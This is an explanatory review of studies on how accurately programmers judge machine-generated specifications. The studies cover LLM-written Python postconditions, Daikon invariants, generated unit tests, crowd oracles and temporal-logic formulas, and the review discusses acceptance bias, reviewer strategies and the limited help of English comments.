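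The function `match_parens` takes two strings of parentheses and returns "Yes" if joining them in some order gives a balanced string, and "No" otherwise. For `()(` and `)` the answer is "Yes", and for `)` and `)` it is "No". A Python solution in *Explain-then-Translate* (2023) keeps a running count, adding 1 for each opening parenthesis and subtracting 1 for each closing one. A string is balanced if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. The solution checks the strings joined in both orders, and it is easy to forget one. *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (Li, Key and Ellis, 2022) shows a program by an OpenAI model that joins the strings only in the order given. It would answer "No" for `)` and `(`, although swapping them gives a balanced string.

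Only 18% of participants accepted the correct postcondition for this function. This may be because an assertion covering the running count and both orders looks complicated, and people distrust expressions they can't easily follow. A general tendency to accept assertions cannot explain this result. The 82% who rejected the incorrect postcondition may not have found its fault, since just as many rejected the correct one.

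`any_int` is the only one of the five where participants clearly distinguished the correct postcondition from the incorrect one. The function returns true if its three arguments are all integers and one of them is the sum of the other two. The incorrect postcondition leaves out the integer requirement, and a reader who checks it against the description point by point will notice. The omission makes the assertion too strict. For example, if it requires the result to be true exactly when one number is the sum of the others, it raises an error for 1.5, 2.5 and 4.0, even though the function correctly returns false.

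These figures come from small groups of people. The 737 responses were spread over 52 postconditions, about 14 each, so the 92% for `common` probably means 12 people out of 13. Kaufman and colleagues also picked out the functions with the most extreme gaps, and extreme results from small groups tend to shrink when someone repeats the experiment. The individual percentages could easily move by 20 points, though closing the gap for `common` would take a much bigger change.

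### Confidence and time

Participants' average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 whether or not the postcondition was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly. A team could not find its mistaken approvals by asking reviewers which ones they felt unsure about.

Time was more informative. Participants who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted it took 97. For correct postconditions the times differed little, at 103 seconds for participants who accepted them and 108 for those who rejected them.

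Some of the extra time may come after a reviewer has already become suspicious, because people who think an assertion is wrong often construct an example to make sure. Participants who never became suspicious had nothing to confirm and moved on. So the extra time doesn't necessarily mean that slowing down helps reviewers catch more wrong assertions, and telling them to spend another 30 seconds might achieve little unless they also knew what to do with the time.

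Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted how accurately participants judged assertions. Most participants were fairly early in their careers, so the result may not apply to specialists in formal specification.

### Why people accept incorrect assertions

Kaufman and colleagues suggest two explanations. Programmers may have an acceptance bias, a tendency to judge a specification right whether or not it is, which the researchers think may be stronger for suggestions from AI. It may also take more mental effort to recognize that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right.

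For acceptance bias, they cite a debugging experiment from *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024). Forty computer science students each worked on four real bugs from open-source Java projects. For some bugs they received a suggested fix, which was either correct or deceptive, meaning it passed all the project's tests but didn't properly repair the bug. When the suggestion was correct, 93% of the students repaired the bug. When it was deceptive, 67.5% submitted a patch that passed the tests but was still wrong, even though the students rated deceptive suggestions lower in quality than correct ones. As in the assertion experiment, there was no sign that experience helped.

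This is good evidence that people accept plausible suggestions, but it doesn't show that they trust machines in particular, because the students did not know whether a person or a program had written the fix. The students also had a better reason to accept a deceptive fix than the people judging assertions had to accept a postcondition, because the fix came with a full set of passing tests and the postconditions came with no supporting evidence.

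The timing data fit the explanation based on effort, and so does the logic of the task. To reject a postcondition, a reviewer has to think of a counterexample, but a short search usually finds none, and the reviewer can then accept it. The two explanations also work together, since a reviewer who expects an assertion to be right will stop looking sooner. The experiment cannot separate them, which would require, for instance, comparing people who believe a colleague wrote the assertion with people who believe a model did.

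### How people reached their judgements

To see how people reason about assertions, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging postconditions for the five functions in the table. Seven were professional developers and three were students. Nine had more than five years of programming experience, but only one had written many assertions. Each judged five postconditions, for 50 judgements in total.

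In 31 of the 50, the participant started with the English description or the comment, formed an expectation and then checked it against the code. In 7 the participant read the code first, and in 10 they went back and forth. In the remaining two, the participant said too little for the researchers to classify the approach. Kaufman and colleagues then identified five strategies for deciding whether a postcondition was right, and people often combined several:

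- **Clause comparison.** The participant matches each condition in the function with a condition in the postcondition. One noticed in this way that an assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion".
- **Logic walk-through.** The participant follows the data through the postcondition step by step and asks whether the result is what the function should return.
- **Positive examples.** The participant picks an input and output that the postcondition accepts.
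- **Negative examples.** The participant finds an input and output from the function that the postcondition rejects. `choose_num` returns the largest even number between x and y, or −1 if there is none. One participant tried 3 and 3, for which the function returns −1, and saw that the assertion would fail.
- **Intuition.** The participant decides that the assertion looks right or wrong without working through it.

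Negative examples are the most reliable way to expose an over-restrictive postcondition, since one is enough to prove the fault. Participants used them in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, but in 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault from another strategy and used the example to confirm it. Participants who thought an assertion was right only occasionally tried to break it, as one did with the correct postcondition for `match_parens`.

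This habit probably explains much of the trouble with `common`. Clause comparison works well when the fault is a missing condition, as in `any_int`. Participants in the main experiment judged five of the ten postconditions for these functions with at least 75% accuracy, and for four of these five, every participant in the think-aloud study used clause comparison. The faulty postcondition for `common` isn't missing a condition, so comparing clauses gives reviewers no reason to suspect it, and those who construct counterexamples only to confirm a suspicion won't construct one.

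Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 judgements and got 7 of them wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. They relied on intuition alone in only three judgements. The comparison exaggerates how harmful intuition is, because people probably fall back on it when an assertion is too hard to work through.

The number of strategies a participant used had no clear relation to accuracy. Some participants had regular habits. One always began with a logic walk-through, another consistently used examples, and a third used a single strategy for four of the five postconditions.

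The ten participants made 11 mistakes in 50 judgements, an accuracy of 78%. In the main experiment, the average accuracy on these five functions was about 58%, giving each postcondition equal weight. Explaining each step aloud may have made people more careful, but the ten were also fairly experienced, a researcher was following their reasoning, and they may have seen a different mix of correct and incorrect postconditions. A study with a larger group could easily test whether talking through an assertion improves the judgement.

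### Which assertions are easier to judge

Kaufman and colleagues also looked for features of postconditions that went with better or worse judgements. They used categories from Endres and colleagues, who also reported how many wrong programs each kind of condition catches. The odds ratios below compare postconditions that contain the condition with those that don't, so a ratio above 1 means that participants judged those with the condition more accurately.

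| Condition | Example | Odds ratio for a right judgement | Wrong programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | `isinstance(return_val, int)` | 2.10 | 27% |
| Arithmetic equality | `return_val[0] == 2 * input_val` | 2.07 | 89% |
| Implication | `(return_val==False) if 'A' not in string` | 0.69 | 64% |
| Property of an element | `return_val[0] % 2 == 0` | 0.66 | 53% |

Type checks are easy to judge but catch few bugs, so a reviewer gains little by correctly approving one. Arithmetic equalities are easier to judge and far stronger. If the result holds up, it would make sense to ask a model for equalities where the task allows them. Implications are harder to judge, perhaps because the reader must track when the condition applies and what the assertion requires when it doesn't.

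The evidence for the first two rows is fairly strong, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.002. The p-values for implications and element properties are 0.05 and 0.07, and Kaufman and colleagues did not correct for testing many features at once, so these two findings may well be due to chance.

Incorrect postconditions were slightly more complex than correct ones by one measure, but this difference did not account for the gap in accuracy. Their cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, averaged 4.85, compared with 4.28 for correct postconditions. Two other measures of complexity showed no significant difference.

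### Do comments help?

A common suggestion is to have the model explain its assertion in English. Kaufman and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test this, and expected good comments to help. They had GPT-3.5 write the comments and compared five conditions: no comment, an exact comment, an under-specified comment that leaves out part of what the postcondition checks, an over-specified comment that adds something the postcondition doesn't check, and an incorrect comment.

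For the correct postcondition of `common`, an exact comment would state that every returned element occurs in both lists and that the result is sorted without repeats. An under-specified comment might state only that the elements occur in both lists. An over-specified one might add that no shared element is missing, which the postcondition does not check. An incorrect one might state that each element occurs in at least one of the lists.

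Comments did not improve accuracy overall, and exact comments brought no significant gain over having none. This held for both correct and incorrect postconditions. Participants took about 94 seconds without a comment and between 105 and 115 seconds with one, and they took longest with exact comments.

The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. If responses were split about evenly among the five conditions, each had around 150, which is too few to reliably detect a gain of five percentage points. But the experiment does show that a good explanation does not make incorrect assertions easy to spot.

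Participants who saw under-specified comments had lower odds of answering correctly than those who saw exact comments (odds ratio 0.58). Their accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% for participants who saw no comment, although Kaufman and colleagues describe that comparison as anecdotal. They were also more confident, averaging 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99 for participants who saw no comment. The evidence for higher confidence (p = 0.005) is stronger than the evidence for lower accuracy (p = 0.037), which might not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

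A likely reason is that people judge the comment instead of the assertion. A comment such as "the result contains the sorted elements that both lists share" fits the description of `common` but leaves out the `count` condition, where the fault is. Models usually shorten when they explain, so reviewers will probably see under-specified comments most often.

The lack of an overall effect agrees with older work on ordinary code comments. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Commenting source code* (2021) summarises an experiment in which 277 programmers fixed bugs and extended code. Whether their solutions were correct depended mainly on the task, and comments had no significant effect.

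Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *VIVERRA*. In their system, a language model writes a C program along with assertions about it. A model checker then tries to verify each assertion on a version of the program in which every loop runs at most five times. For each assertion that passes, the system adds an English translation to the program as a comment. Crowdworkers with a background in information technology answered a multiple-choice question about a program, with or without these comments. Across 400 completed tasks, accuracy was higher with the comments on eight of the ten questions. On one question, about the order in which a program prints the parts of a graph, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

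The two experiments measured different things. Wu and colleagues based each question on one of the verified facts, so participants with comments could often find the answer written in the program. They had to understand the code with the help of statements that a machine had checked. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, participants had to judge whether the statement itself was true, and the comment came from a model that could be wrong. Wu and colleagues' result suggests that English comments are useful once something other than the reader has shown them to be true.

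### Weak postconditions

Only participants' ratings of how fully a postcondition described the function show how well they noticed weak postconditions. For the correct postconditions, Kaufman and colleagues compared these ratings with mutant-based completeness scores and found a correlation of 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement in ranking.

Kaufman and colleagues conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. The correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it is weak. Squaring it suggests that the scores account for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. Participants had some sense of which postconditions were stronger, but their ratings would be little help in identifying the weak ones.

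Participants also rated correct postconditions as slightly more complete than incorrect ones (2.66 versus 2.35). They seem to have noticed something about the faulty items without acting on it, like the students who submitted fixes they had rated as poor.

No participant had to decide whether a postcondition was strong enough to approve, so the experiment did not measure how often programmers wrongly approve weak specifications. A low rating does not show that a programmer would reject an assertion, because they can rate it as incomplete and still be content to use it. A machine could also have done the task participants were given, since running each function on enough inputs would have exposed every incorrect postcondition.

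### How far the results carry over

Kaufman and colleagues note that all their participants were students or software company employees in the United States, and that people elsewhere may read assertions differently. HumanEval also consists of single, short functions whose behaviour mostly fits into one assertion. The researchers expect people to do worse on larger programs and on sets of several assertions, which seems likely, but they did not test this.

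The assertions came from models that are now three years old, and newer models make a different mix of mistakes for reviewers to catch. Kaufman and colleagues argue that the models' age matters little because their study was about people, not models. They are partly right, since an assertion is equally hard to read whoever wrote it.

In *SpecMind*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2026) generated postconditions for the same 164 HumanEval functions. Their system has a model propose a postcondition, reports whether it passes the tests and what share of the mutants it rejects, and lets the model try again. At best, 99.4% of the postconditions were correct, and the completeness score was 89.6%. Because the model had feedback from the same kind of test that defines correctness, the first figure shows that over-restrictive assertions rarely survive when there is working code to test them on, not that the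 model understood the task almost perfectly. A reviewer of postconditions from such a system would seldom see the fault that Kaufman and colleagues studied, and would mostly have to notice what an assertion fails to rule out.

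## What did earlier studies of machine-generated invariants and tests find?

Programmers were checking machine-generated specifications two decades before language models began to write them. Early tools inferred specifications from a program's code or from its behavior when run, and people had to discard the incorrect ones. A 2002 study suggested that this was easy, but a 2012 study that used the same tool and some of the same code found that people made many errors.

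### How Daikon infers invariants

The best known of these tools is Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues developed around 2000. As Nimmer and Ernst explain in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* (2002), Daikon runs a program on a set of tests and records the values of its variables whenever a method starts or returns. It has about three dozen templates for invariants, such as "x is less than y", and fills them in with the variables available at each point. It discards any candidate that a recorded value contradicts, which quickly eliminates most of them. It then drops candidates that could easily be coincidences or that follow from others, and reports the rest.

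Take `StackAr`, a textbook Java class that stores a stack in an array of fixed size. Its variable `topOfStack` holds the position of the top item, or −1 when the stack is empty. Suppose that every test creates a stack of capacity 10 and then adds and removes a few objects. The candidates that survive would include these:

```
topOfStack >= -1
topOfStack <= theArray.length - 1
theArray.length == 10
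```

The first two invariants hold for every stack. The last only happened to hold in the tests, and adding one test with a stack of capacity 5 would eliminate it.

Better tests make such accidents rarer. When Nimmer and Ernst ran Daikon on `StackAr` with only a few example calls, a verifier could confirm 54% of the suggested invariants. With tests written to exercise the whole class, it could confirm all the invariants Daikon suggested. For `QueueAr`, a more difficult queue class, the share rose from 37% to 74%.

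Better tests don't help with an invariant that describes a bug. If a method returns the wrong answer in every run, Daikon will report that behavior as an invariant. In his thesis, *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications* (2002), Nimmer acknowledges that generated specifications describe what a program does, which may differ from what the programmer intended. He thinks this is less harmful than it may seem, because the specification of a nearly correct program is close to the intended one and the programmer can correct it. But the programmer can do that only if they can tell which invariants are wrong.

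### Sorting invariants with a verifier

Nimmer and Ernst recruited experienced programmers, most of them graduate students at MIT or the University of Washington, and analysed the work of 41. Participants had to annotate a Java class until ESC/Java stopped giving warnings. ESC/Java tries to prove that code will not fail at run time, for example by reading past the end of an array. Each participant worked on two of three textbook classes, with an hour for each. Some had to write nearly all the annotations themselves. Others started with invariants that Daikon had inferred from poor, middling or good tests, and had to remove the wrong ones and add any that were missing. A further group had help from Houdini, which deletes annotations that a verifier refutes.

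The wrong suggestions did no measurable harm. Participants who started with Daikon's output took no longer than the others, and their final annotations were just as accurate. Across all groups, ESC/Java could verify 98% of the final annotations for the two easier classes and 88% for `QueueAr`. With Daikon or Houdini, 71% of attempts at the two easier classes succeeded, compared with 36% without either. Nobody finished `QueueAr`. Participants who had Daikon output from good tests also wrote more true properties than the proof needed, which made their specifications more complete.

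In interviews, most participants said that removing Daikon's incorrect annotations was easy, and Nimmer and Ernst concluded that users "effortlessly discard poor suggestions". The 98% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because participants had to get rid of every warning to finish, so anyone who succeeded had no unverifiable annotations left. Nimmer and Ernst also didn't report how often people deleted true invariants, which would have done little harm unless the proof depended on them.

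Participants said ESC/Java's warnings quickly pointed them to postconditions that did not hold. They had more trouble when the tool couldn't prove a true property, because they had to work out what else to add. Some also wrongly believed that in `DisjSets`, a class that groups elements into trees, a parent always has a lower index than its child. This was true in the weaker tests and in the textbook's diagrams, so they spent time trying to prove it. They could not have ended up approving this false invariant, because the task required a proof.

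### Sorting invariants on paper

In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues gave participants no verifier, because testers often don't have one. The participants were 11 graduate students at KAIST and 19 undergraduates at Kyungpook National University, both in South Korea. Each student received a printout of one Java class with Daikon's invariants written into it. The classes were `StackAr` again, `Matrix` from a linear algebra package, and `PolyFunction`, which represents polynomials. Each printout had 84 to 127 invariants, depending on the class and the university, and 65% to 83% of them were correct. The students first spent 20 to 25 minutes writing five invariants of their own to get to know the code. They then marked each of Daikon's invariants as correct or incorrect, or left it blank.

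The researchers told the students to assume that the code was right, so an invariant was incorrect only if some run of the code could violate it. All the incorrect invariants were therefore over-restrictive. The table shows the average error rates, leaving out the blanks.

| Class | Students | Correct invariants rejected | Incorrect invariants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `StackAr` | Graduate | 9.1% | 44.5% |
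| `Matrix` | Graduate | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| `PolyFunction` | Graduate | 28.6% | 53.9% |
| `StackAr` | Undergraduate | 25.5% | 58.6% |
| `Matrix` | Undergraduate | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| `PolyFunction` | Undergraduate | 31.7% | 45.3% |

If each row has equal weight, the students rejected 25% of the correct invariants and accepted 45% of the incorrect ones. In the 2026 experiment on model-written assertions, participants rejected 26% of the correct assertions and accepted 51% of the incorrect ones. The experiments are so different that the close match is probably partly luck, but in both, people accepted too many incorrect statements.

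At these error rates, reviewing the invariants sometimes did little to reduce the share that were incorrect. `StackAr` had 55 correct invariants and 30 incorrect ones. At the undergraduates' average rates, a student would keep 41 of the correct ones and about 18 of the incorrect ones, lowering the incorrect share only from 35% to about 30%. The graduate students who judged `Matrix` did best, cutting the incorrect share from 18% to 7%.

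The reliability of these figures depends on how Staats and colleagues decided which invariants were correct. They had hoped to prove correctness, but none of the roughly ten tools they tried was usable, so they searched for counterexamples instead. They ran 100,000 random tests, then a separate random tester for 24 hours on each class, and three of the researchers examined the remaining invariants. They counted an invariant as correct if they found no counterexample. The invariants they marked incorrect are therefore certainly incorrect, but a few they marked correct may be wrong, in which case some of the students' rejections were right.

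### Why did people make mistakes?

Staats and colleagues found no correlation above 0.3 between the students' accuracy and the length of the invariants, the operators and variables in them, or the students' grades, programming experience and confidence. No combination of these factors predicted the errors well. There was also no significant evidence that the larger classes were harder. Only three to seven students judged each class at each university, so the study could have missed moderate effects.

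But in most groups, the students who judged the difficult invariants correctly also tended to have the best overall scores, so the errors weren't random. Students also differed widely. Among the undergraduates who judged `PolyFunction`, one recognised 7% of the incorrect invariants and another 86%.

Staats and colleagues then read the incorrect invariants that more than 80% of students had accepted. One kind of mistake involved a value with two meanings. The method `top` in `StackAr` returns the object at the top of the stack, or `null` if the stack is empty, and Daikon inferred this:

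```
ensures (topOfStack == -1) <==> (\result == null);
```

Under this invariant, the result is `null` exactly when the stack is empty. But a program can push `null` onto the stack, and `top` then returns `null` even though the stack is not empty. Another misleading case involved `pairwiseEqual`, a helper function that compares two arrays. It returns false when both are `null`, so an invariant that seems trivially true fails on that input. In both cases, the invariant matches how most people would think the code works, and only an unusual input shows that it is wrong. The repeated value that breaks the faulty postcondition for `common` is another such input.

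Some of these errors may also be disagreements about which inputs are allowed. Nimmer and Ernst print an annotated version of `StackAr` that includes nearly the same property in the specification of `topAndPop`, a method that removes and returns the top object. The property is true if a precondition forbids pushing `null`. Staats and colleagues had removed all of Daikon's preconditions, because a tester can't know which inputs the designer meant to allow. A student who accepted the invariant for `top` may have assumed that stacks don't contain `null`.

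### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is probably that Nimmer and Ernst's participants could run ESC/Java in 5 to 15 seconds and read its warnings about wrong invariants. The students in the 2012 study worked from a printout and couldn't run the code, so they had to find each counterexample in their heads.

The 2012 students also had less time, with 35 or 60 minutes for all their invariants, or between 24 and 42 seconds each. People who judged model-written assertions in the 2026 experiment took around 100 seconds each. But time alone doesn't explain the errors. The graduate students who judged `StackAr` had the most time per invariant and still accepted 44.5% of the incorrect ones, while those who judged `Matrix` had about 28 seconds per invariant and accepted 26.1%.

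Experience may have mattered too, since the 2002 participants had been programming for almost 12 years on average. Neither study gave similar people the same invariants with and without a verifier, so the size of each effect is unknown.

Even if the verifier explains most of the difference, it detects only some of the problems with generated invariants. ESC/Java can expose an invariant that holds only because of the tests that were run, such as a stack's capacity always being 10, but it doesn't warn about an invariant that accurately describes a bug.

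### Generated tests that record a bug

Test generators have the same problem. EvoSuite for Java and Microsoft's IntelliTest for C# choose inputs that reach as much of the code as possible, run the code, and write the observed output into the test as the expected result. If a faulty version of `common` kept repeats, a generator could produce this test:

```
assert common([1, 1, 2], [1, 4]) == [1, 1]
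```

The test passes because its expected result came from the faulty code. The tester has to notice that the answer should be [1]. This assertion rejects the right output and accepts a wrong one, so approving it hides a bug. The over-restrictive invariants in the 2012 study would at least have caused false alarms.

*Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with 97 participants, most of them students. Participants had an hour to test a Java class in which the researchers had planted five faults. The class's documentation described what it was supposed to do. Some participants wrote all their tests by hand. Others started with tests generated by EvoSuite and had to correct any assertion that recorded faulty behavior as correct.

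EvoSuite's tests ran far more of the code, but across the two experiments its users found no more bugs than people who tested by hand. In the first experiment, which had 49 participants, the final tests of EvoSuite users executed an average of 91% of the statements in `Option`, a class that represents command-line options, compared with 38% for manual testers. Yet EvoSuite users found an average of 0.4 of the class's five faults, while manual testers found 0.9. On one of the other two classes, EvoSuite users averaged 2.3 faults and manual testers 2.6, and on the other both groups averaged 1.0. Each group had only six to nine people per class, so these gaps are not good evidence that EvoSuite makes testers worse. The results do show that running faulty code is not enough to find a bug if nobody recognises that the output is wrong.

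Fraser and colleagues also counted the tests that failed on the correct version of each class. Such a test asserts the wrong behaviour, usually because it recorded a fault that nobody corrected. EvoSuite users who tested `Option` submitted an average of 8.5 such tests out of about 47, while people who wrote their own tests averaged 1.2.

In this experiment, people may have missed faults because they ran out of time or never read the relevant test. Honfi and Micskei (2017), in *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, removed much of this uncertainty by asking for a verdict on every test. Their 54 participants were master's students in Budapest who had taken a course on testing. Each student judged 15 tests that IntelliTest had generated for five methods from one of two projects, the Bitcoin library NBitcoin or the numerical library Math.NET Numerics. The researchers had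 inserted three faults into each project. Students compared the tests with comments describing the methods, and could run the tests and step through the code in a debugger.

The median error rate was 33% for tests that recorded a fault and 25% for correct tests. Only two of the 54 students judged all 15 tests correctly. Students missed an average of 40% of the fault-recording tests in Math.NET and 23% in NBitcoin. The researchers had put the Math.NET faults outside the class under test, so students had to look further to find them. Judging a test took an average of 147 seconds in NBitcoin and 114 in Math.NET. *Classifying generated white-box tests* (Honfi and Micskei, 2021) reported on a later version of the study with 106 participants and again concluded that the task is not trivial.

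These students made fewer false approvals than most groups in the 2012 study, but they had more time and a narrower task. A test covers one input, so a student only has to work out one answer. Being able to run the code helped them understand it, but a passing test was no evidence that the expected result was right.

Students' years of programming had no significant effect. Those with one to two years of industrial work were less accurate on correct tests than those with under six months (73% against 84%). Honfi and Micskei compared these two groups after seeing that accuracy differed with work experience, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

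Many of the mistakes involved cases that the documentation didn't settle. One correct NBitcoin test required an exception that the method's comment didn't mention, and more students got it wrong than right. Another correct test gave a Math.NET method the number 171. The documentation said that factorials of numbers above 170 overflow, but not how. The method returns infinity, and the students had probably expected an exception. A third test expected the faulty result of a method that counts the ways to choose k items from n. The researchers had deleted the check for k being larger than n, and the comment didn't mention that case, so students had to rely on what they knew about combinations to catch the fault.

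### Asking a crowd

In *CrowdOracles* (2013), Pastore, Mariani and Fraser tried to make up for unreliable individual reviewers by asking several paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers saw a test from EvoSuite with links to the documentation of the methods it used. For each assertion, they could answer that it was fine, that the documentation was not detailed enough to decide, that the assertion should be removed, or that it was wrong, in which case they had to write a replacement.

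Unscreened workers did poorly. Only 38% of their answers were right, compared with the 25% expected from choosing among the four options at random, and they recognised only 20% of the wrong assertions. The researchers then required workers to pass a short exam with three tests of a Java list, two of which contained a mistake.

The screened workers did much better, giving the right answer 90% of the time on 50 assertions about Java's `Stack` class, which has clear documentation. They missed 13% of the wrong assertions and rejected 8% of the correct ones. When they marked an assertion as wrong and supplied a replacement, the replacement was right 87% of the time.

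The workers did less well on seven harder assertions from open-source libraries, getting 69% right. They rejected 38% of the correct assertions and accepted 22% of the wrong ones, so they leaned towards rejecting. One correct assertion stated that a hash map created with an initial capacity of 174 has a capacity of 3. The library uses the number only as a starting point for its own calculation, but the documentation suggests otherwise, and workers expected 174. Seven assertions are too few to show how common this is, but it fits the 2026 result for `match_parens`, where most people rejected the correct postcondition as well as the incorrect one. People may well reject a correct assertion if it conflicts with what they expect.

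Pastore and colleagues also tested a voting rule that accepts an answer if at least 60% of workers choose it. With five workers for each `Stack` assertion, the crowd reached the right verdict 93% of the time, the wrong one 4% of the time, and none in the remaining cases. On the harder assertions, it was right 52% of the time and wrong 33% of the time. Using 20 workers instead of five only reduced the wrong verdicts to 29%. Adding reviewers can correct one person's mistake, but not a misunderstanding that most of them share because they all read the same unclear documentation.

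## Do people read formal logic and contracts accurately, and does training help?

The experiments so far used Python assertions, Java invariants and unit tests, so participants knew most of the notation. Formal specifications often use logic that most programmers have never studied. People with some training can usually paraphrase a short formula or draw a simple conclusion from it. They are much worse at judging whether a formula rules out everything it should, which an approver needs to know.

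### Two formulas in temporal logic

Temporal logic describes behaviour over time. A formula is true or false of a whole run, meaning the sequence of states that a system passes through. Roboticists often use signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits. Suppose that a robot moves across a grid one square at a time:

```
G[0,20] (distance_to_enemy >= 1)
F[0,10] (distance_to_flag < 1)
```

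`G` means "always" and `F` means "eventually". The brackets give the range of steps. The upper formula means "always, from step 0 to step 20, the robot is at least one square away from the enemy." The lower one means "eventually, within 10 steps, the robot is at the flag."

Now suppose that the robot wins a game by fetching the flag and bringing it home without meeting the enemy. It seems enough to add a formula about home:

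```
F[0,20] (distance_to_home < 1)
```

But a robot that starts at home satisfies this at step 0. A plan in which it walks to the flag and stays there meets all three formulas and doesn't win. To fix the order of events, one has to put one "eventually" inside another:

```
F[0,10] (distance_to_flag < 1 and F[0,10] (distance_to_home < 1))
```

This requires the robot to reach the flag within 10 steps and then to reach home within 10 steps of that moment.

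### Does a formula guarantee a win?

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge formulas of this kind. The formulas applied to a game of capture the flag on a grid, where the blue team had to take a flag and return it home while avoiding any stationary red agents. Participants read the rules and an explanation of the notation, and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case gave a starting position and a specification, and participants chose one of three answers: the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfies it wins for blue; it was invalid because no plan can satisfy it; or it was invalid because some plan that satisfies it lets blue lose. Participants earned $5, plus 67 cents for each right answer and a chance of a $25 bonus.

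This experiment tests completeness. A valid specification must reject every plan in which blue can lose, though it may also reject many winning plans. A specification that accepts a losing plan is too weak. The experiments on assertions and invariants asked people to spot over-restrictive statements, so this is a rare measurement of how well people spot weak ones.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That is better than random guessing among three answers, which would give 33%, but worse than answering "valid" every time, which would be expected to score about 50% because half of the 60 cases were valid.

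People did best on the valid specifications, where they were right significantly more often than wrong (Cohen's d = 0.82, a large effect). They did worst on the specifications that allowed a loss, where they were wrong significantly more often than right, and this effect was even larger (d = −1.12).

Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the robot example, a reader would picture the robot fetching the flag and walking home, check that the three formulas hold, and approve them. Many of the programmers who judged Python assertions took a similar shortcut, mostly trying to break an assertion only after they began to suspect it. Finding a weakness is also harder in that the reader has to invent a bad plan that the formulas accept, and nothing on the page suggests one.

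The 45% is not an estimate for programmers, because Siu and colleagues recruited mostly volunteers from the general public, and only 13 of the 62 participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. The tendency to answer "valid" probably extends to trained readers, because Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed another team's data, in which students and researchers who knew temporal logic judged single runs.

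The specifications were also short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Within that range, longer and more deeply nested ones tended to be slightly harder, but not significantly so. Siu and colleagues note that all but the simplest mobile robots would need more complicated rules than these.

### Formula, text and tree

Siu and colleagues presented the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, English text with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented, and a decision tree, which machine learning researchers often describe as easy to interpret. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats.

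Participants still tended to prefer the text, and several said it helped to see the symbols' meaning written out. Opinions on the tree were the most divided. The experiment could have missed a small benefit from one of the formats, but unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle, because the text had none. A reader of the text "at some step from 0 to 20, the robot is at home" still has to notice that step 0 counts.

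Adding software design diagrams to a formal specification may help people understand it faster. In *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification* (2007), a study of 41 third-year and master's students, participants completed comprehension tasks more quickly with a specification that combined such diagrams with the formal notation B than with one in text alone. The study measured how efficiently students understood a specification, so it doesn't show whether diagrams help people find faults.

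Researchers who study autonomous systems often claim that people can easily interpret formal logic. Siu and colleagues searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that made this claim. Three of these cited social science research to support it, and none included a study in which people other than the authors interpreted a specification.

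### How people misread temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied which mistakes people make with linear temporal logic. Their project began after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist introduced the logic with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Linear temporal logic has no time limits. Besides "always" and "eventually", it has operators for "in the next state" (written `after` in the examples below) and `until`.

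Greenman and colleagues built a survey from questions that 90 students in a university logic course had written for each other, choosing the ones that caused the most errors. Two later classes took the survey, as did a group of researchers who had already used the logic. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether a given run satisfied a formula. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

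| Group | Wrong when translating a formula into English | Wrong when translating English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Many reading errors concerned `until`. `Red until Green` requires the green light to come on at some point and the red light to be on in every state before that. In 34 of the 427 English translations, people treated the formula as if green might never come on. In 21, they assumed that red must go off when green comes on, which the formula does not require. The second mistake is more dangerous for someone approving a specification, because it makes the specification seem stricter than it is. Another 24 translations put a correct condition at the wrong moment, for instance one state too early.

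Some people also overlooked that an "if" may never apply. One formula was:

```
always(Red => (after(not Red) and after(after(Red))))
```

Each time the red light is on, this formula requires it to go off one state later and then come straight back on. Several people translated this as "red blinks forever". But the formula is also true if the light never comes on, so approving it as a specification for a blinking light would allow a broken one.

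When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out an "always", which occurred in 64 of 398 answers. For example, a requirement might be that whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on then or later. Without `always` at the front, the formula requires blue only if red is on in the first state, so if red first comes on later, blue never has to come on.

A subtler mistake came up when Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula to express that red is on in exactly one state:

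```
eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))
```

This accepts a light that flashes many times before it goes off for good. The writer is probably thinking of the first time red comes on, but `eventually` can refer to any time. Twelve of the 2021 students, three of the 2022 students and two researchers in formal methods made this error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. Both mistakes produce weak specifications.

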